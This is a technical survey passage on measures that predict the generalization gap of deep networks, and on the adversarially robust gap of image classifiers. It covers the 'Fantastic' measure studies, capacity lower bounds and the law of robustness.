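The bounds for deep networks are far larger than any possible error rate, but the quantities in them, such as weight norms, could still help to compare networks. If networks with larger norms usually have larger gaps, the norms may help explain the gaps. To test a measure, researchers train many networks, compute the measure for each one, and check whether it ranks the networks in the same order as their gaps.

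Researchers usually score a measure by Kendall's rank correlation τ. Each pair of networks counts as +1 if the one with the larger measure also has the larger gap, and as −1 if it has the smaller gap. The value of τ is the average over all pairs, so τ = 0.5 means that the measure orders 75% of pairs correctly. The correlation describes only the tested networks and may not hold for others. A bound on the gap applies to every network in its class, but it may be too loose to rank them.

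### Tests on ordinarily trained networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of this kind, without adversarial attacks. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and compared more than 40 measures. They varied seven settings, including width, depth, batch size and learning rate, and stopped each run at the same training loss so that differences in how well the networks fit the training data would not drive the results.

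A measure can score well by tracking only one setting. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that identified a network's depth perfectly but otherwise guessed at random would reach τ = 0.36 on their networks. They therefore also computed τ within groups of networks that differed in a single setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure would score 0.11 on this stricter test.

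Sharpness measures, which describe how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly, predicted the gap best overall. Many norm-based measures predicted it poorly, and the product of the layers' spectral norms had a strong negative correlation with the gap.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that averages hide failures. They judged 24 measures by their worst result over families of experimental settings, using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. For at least one change of settings, each measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in the gap. Most measures predicted the effects of changing training-set size well, but none reliably predicted the effects of changing width or depth.

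They use a linear classifier to explain how a valid bound can contain a quantity that does not cause the gap. A support vector machine picks the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The norm, or length, of those weights reflects how close the data lie to the boundary, and it gives a valid bound on the risk. But the norm is informative only because the training rule ties it to the data. Doubling the weights after training doubles the norm but changes no prediction, so the risk stays the same.

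More recently, *Position* (2025) argued that many measures are still fragile. Small changes in network size, optimizer or stopping rule can change the measures substantially while barely affecting how well the network generalizes.

### A test on 1,344 networks under attack

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, ran the same kind of study on the robust gap. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and measured robust accuracy with ten-step PGD. They varied eight settings: the architecture (ResNet-18 or one of two larger Wide ResNets), the training method (ordinary training, PGD training, TRADES or MART), the number of attack steps, the optimizer, the batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping.

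The robust gaps ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks resisted every attack on their training images, but none exceeded 65% robust accuracy on the test images.

The table gives τ for selected measures, first over all networks and then averaged over groups that share an architecture, a training method or a similar robust training loss.

| Measure | All networks | Same architecture | Same training method | Similar robust training loss |
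|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.03 | n/a | −0.02 | −0.23 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.10 |
| Distance from initial weights | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Robust training loss | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.58 | −0.12 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0.06 |
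| Sharpness | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| Size of input gradient | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.45 | −0.35 |

The number of weights is almost unrelated to the gap (τ = −0.03). With only three architectures, a third of all pairs have the same number of weights and count as zero, which limits τ to between −0.67 and 0.67, but −0.03 is small even within that range. Among networks with similar robust training loss, the larger ones had slightly smaller gaps.

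The product of Frobenius norms, which appears in the Rademacher bounds, is informative about the gap only when comparing networks of the same architecture, where it orders about 68% of pairs correctly. Its logarithm is roughly between 50 and 100 for ResNet-18 and between 140 and 200 for the smaller Wide ResNet. If these are natural logarithms, the product is at least 10^17 times as large for the Wide ResNet, so a bound based on it would be larger for every Wide ResNet than for every ResNet-18. The product of spectral norms, which appears in the sharper bounds, had no clear correlation with the gap under any condition.

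The path norm did best among the weight-based measures. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones and adds up the outputs. Kim and colleagues report τ = 0.68 for its logarithm in an analysis that accounts for robust training loss, but the average τ within narrow bands of that loss is only 0.25.

### Fit to the training set as a predictor

Robust training loss has by far the strongest correlation with the gap. The correlation is negative, so networks that fit the attacked training images better tend to have larger gaps. When two networks differed only in the number of attack steps used in training, the one with the lower loss had the larger gap in 93% of cases.

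Robust training loss predicts the gap largely because the gap is robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy, and the loss closely tracks robust training accuracy. No network exceeded 65% robust accuracy on the test set, so any network with perfect robust training accuracy had a gap of at least 35 points. This relationship doesn't explain why robust test accuracy stays low. Kim and colleagues found the highest robust test accuracies at intermediate losses, between 0.5 and 1.0.

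The negative correlation for input gradients, which measure how quickly the loss changes with the image, is harder to explain in this way. It means that networks less sensitive to their inputs tend to have larger gaps. Kim and colleagues computed the gradients on training images, where a close fit makes both the loss and its gradient small. However, the correlation remains at −0.35 among networks with similar robust training loss, stronger than for any other measure. Kim and colleagues conclude that input gradients could be a valuable regularizer, but a correlation across trained networks does not show how raising or lowering the gradients during training would affect the gap.

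Sharpness measures, the most promising predictors of the generalization gap in ordinary training, had almost no correlation with the robust gap. Among networks that fit the attacked images well and were trained without early stopping, those with sharper minima even had smaller gaps.

### Conclusions that depend on the training method

Earlier work proposed boundary thickness, a measure of how wide the region between two classes is, as an indicator of the robust gap. Boundary thickness works well among networks trained with plain PGD, the only kind the earlier work compared, but fails across the full collection. The earlier conclusion did not carry over to networks trained with TRADES and MART.

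Including ordinarily trained networks can also create a correlation. The number of possible setting combinations implies that 192 of the 1,344 networks were trained this way. Their robust gap is close to zero because almost every attack on them succeeds, so a measure can score well merely by separating them from the rest. Kim and colleagues give this explanation for the τ = 0.59 of one flatness measure computed on attacked images. The same effect probably contributes to the result for robust training loss, whose correlation weakens from −0.78 to an average of −0.58 within training methods and varies widely between them.

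To check these results, Kim and colleagues computed the measures for more than 100 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Robust training loss, margins and input gradients again correlated with the gap on all three datasets. The path norm did not (τ = 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on CIFAR-100), although its correlation reached 0.55 among CIFAR-100 networks of the same architecture. This check covers other architectures and datasets, but the same group ran it. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) cites the negative correlations as evidence that a reliable measure is hard to find, and proposes a new one.

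### Wider and deeper networks

Network size can have an effect even when its correlation with the gap is near zero, because a larger network can raise robust accuracy on both training and test images. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, making the layers of a residual network ten times as wide cut the robust training loss from 1.11 to 0.02. Test accuracy under PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%, so most of the added capacity went into fitting the training set, and the gap almost certainly widened.

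The gap grows less with network size when training methods limit overfitting. When Luo and colleagues used HICAT without added data, the gap was only 1.7 points wider for Wide ResNet-28-10 than for the smaller VGG-16, while AutoAttack accuracy was 7.6 points higher. The two networks also differ in design, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of width or depth.

In a related test, Chu reports that the difference between adversarial and ordinary Rademacher complexity does not grow sharply as networks become wider or deeper. This difference is a property of the hypothesis class, so a trained network's gap could still widen or narrow.

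Scaling studies usually report robust test accuracy but not the gap. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) summarizes earlier work on images in which more depth, width and unlabeled data all improved robustness, though scale alone did not solve the problem. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) trained networks whose output can change by at most one unit per unit of change in the input, and found that adding images eventually stopped helping unless the networks also grew.

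A network can also be too large for the amount of computation available. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted scaling laws to 238 training runs on CIFAR-10. According to these laws, the previous record-holding model was too large for the amount of computation used, and a better balance of model and dataset size matched its robustness with 20% less computation.

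### Networks too small to be robust

Theory gives two reasons why robustness may take more capacity. The first is that a network large enough to fit its training set robustly may still be too small to represent any classifier that is robust on new data. Li, Jin and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for well-separated classes, a ReLU network with roughly np weights can robustly fit n examples of input dimension p. They also proved that for some data, low robust risk requires a number of weights exponential in p, even if a linear classifier is perfect without an attacker.

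A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first 20 coordinates of an input are each 0 or 1, so that they form one of the 2^20 (about a million) corners of a cube, and each corner has an arbitrary label. A 21st coordinate is 0.05 for positive examples and −0.05 for negative ones, so a linear classifier can label every example correctly from the sign of that coordinate.

An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.1 can set the last coordinate to zero. A robust classifier then has to encode the label of each corner. Such a classifier exists because different corners stay far apart under attack, but the class must be able to produce almost any labeling of a million fixed points. Counting labelings shows that, for some choice of labels, every classifier in the class has a robust risk above 10% unless the class has a VC dimension of at least about 12% of the number of corners,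 or 120,000. Without the attacker, halfspaces were enough, and their VC dimension is only 22. The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows at most polynomially with its number of weights, so the number of weights must grow exponentially with p.

Fitting a sample takes far fewer weights. The network can round the first 20 coordinates to 0 or 1 and then use one unit to recognize each positive training example. This takes about 20 weights per positive example, plus a small rounding layer.

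The theorem gives a lower bound on robust risk, and it implies a large gap only while the network can fit its training set. With a fixed network and enough data, robust training error rises toward the robust risk and the gap closes, although the classifier remains poor. A larger network would not be enough for low robust risk either, because if the labels of the corners are random, a learner of any size that has seen 1,000 of them can only guess the rest.

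No one knows how much of the gap on photographs comes from limited expressive power, because the hard labelings are arbitrary, unlike those of photographs. Li and colleagues also studied data on a surface of lower dimension k. The network size needed is then at most exponential in k instead of p, but for some data it still grows exponentially.

### The law of robustness

The other theoretical reason concerns smoothness. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, so an attack of size ε changes the output by at most Lε. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more weights than fitting it at all. Let σ² be the noise variance in the labels, and suppose a network with m weights has a squared training error at least β below σ², which means it has fitted some of the noise. Then,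 up to a logarithmic factor, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

L ≥ β·√(np/m).

About n weights are usually enough to fit n labels, but keeping L constant requires about np.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional data. On the unit sphere in p dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√p of its average at most points. To fit noise, a function's values at the training points must correlate with the label noise. For a function fixed in advance, this correlation is typically about L/√(np), and the chance that it reaches β falls at least exponentially in β²np/L². A class with m bounded weights effectively contains e^m different functions, ignoring the logarithmic factor. The union bound then implies that fitting the noise requires m to be at least of order β²np/L², which rearranges to the law.

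For CIFAR-10, np is about 154 million. A Wide ResNet-28-10 has about 36 million weights, so √(np/m) is about 2. But the pixels of a photograph are strongly related, so isoperimetry may hold only with a much smaller effective dimension. If that dimension were 50, about 2.5 million weights would be enough.

The law gives only a necessary condition, so a large network that fits noisy labels need not be smooth. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) studies regression with infinitely wide networks and inputs of fixed dimension. With early stopping, the adversarial risk of these networks falls at the best possible rate. But the smallest-norm predictor that fits the noisy sample exactly has diverging adversarial risk, despite the infinite width.

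*The Price of Robustness* (2026) tests whether width affects class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, in fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Stability increased with width, but the networks were trained for different lengths of time, and longer training itself increases margins. Narrow networks needed up to seven epochs to reach 99% training accuracy, while the widest needed only two. When all networks trained for seven epochs, stability rose with width across the whole range of widths.

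### From smoothness to the robust gap

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalization. In February 2026, Mandal and colleagues, in *Does Order Matter*, claimed to have solved this problem. Their lower bound on the gap extends to predictors that fit only part of the noise:

robust gap ≥ β − 2Lε√(σ² − β) − L²ε².

They combine it with an upper bound for all functions with Lipschitz constant L. The highest and lowest values of such a function within distance ε of x also have Lipschitz constant L as functions of x. An attacker therefore at most doubles the Rademacher complexity of the squared loss, which is of order L·n^(−1/p) for this class. (In the class of VC dimension 1 on which proper learners fail, taking the worst case over U(x) produces functions far more complex than the hypotheses.) Together, the two bounds imply that a predictor that fits the noise must have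 a large Lipschitz constant.

If the predictor fits exactly and the sample is large, L must be at least roughly σ/ε. But the same predictor also fits the unaltered data, so the bound without an attacker applies too. That bound is of order n^(1/p), which Wu, Huang and Zhang found in 2023 for general bounded data, and it grows with n. The attack therefore does not strengthen the requirement on L.

These bounds do not include the number of weights, so they do not connect the gap to network size, the central quantity in Bubeck and Sellke's law. They also require noisy labels. If σ is zero, the lower bound on the gap is no longer positive, but adversarially trained networks have large gaps on CIFAR-10, where few labels are wrong.

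Mandal and colleagues then measured L on MNIST. They trained networks in 100 combinations of network size (25,000 to 2.4 million weights) and training set size (1,000 to 10,000 images). They used the steepest slope between any two training images as a lower estimate of L and found that it grew like n^0.16·m^0.03, though this fit explains only 31% of the variation. Taking the effective dimension to be 10, they judge this growth closer to the n^0.1 of Wu and colleagues than to the √(n/m) of Bubeck and Sellke.

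The comparison is weak for three reasons. Both laws are lower bounds, so a measured L can depart from both formulas without contradicting either law. In 75 of the 100 combinations, the network has more weights than n times the effective dimension, so L can stay constant under Bubeck and Sellke's law. The estimate of L also tends to rise with n regardless of the network, because ten times as many images give about a hundred times as many pairs to search.

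Mandal and colleagues limited the outputs to between −1 and 1, which adds another problem. If most outputs are close to these limits, the steepest slope is about 2 divided by the distance between the two closest images with opposite outputs. That distance depends on the data and barely on the number of weights. For random points in 10 dimensions, it would shrink like n^(−0.2), so the estimate would grow like n^0.2. The reported 95% confidence interval for the exponent, 0.105 to 0.212, includes 0.2 and narrowly excludes the predicted 0.1.

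Mandal and colleagues also trained the networks with cross-entropy loss, while the theory concerns squared loss. They acknowledge this mismatch and plan experiments on CIFAR and ImageNet. They did not train any network adversarially or measure a robust gap, so the experiment does not test the claimed link between the Lipschitz constant and robust generalization.
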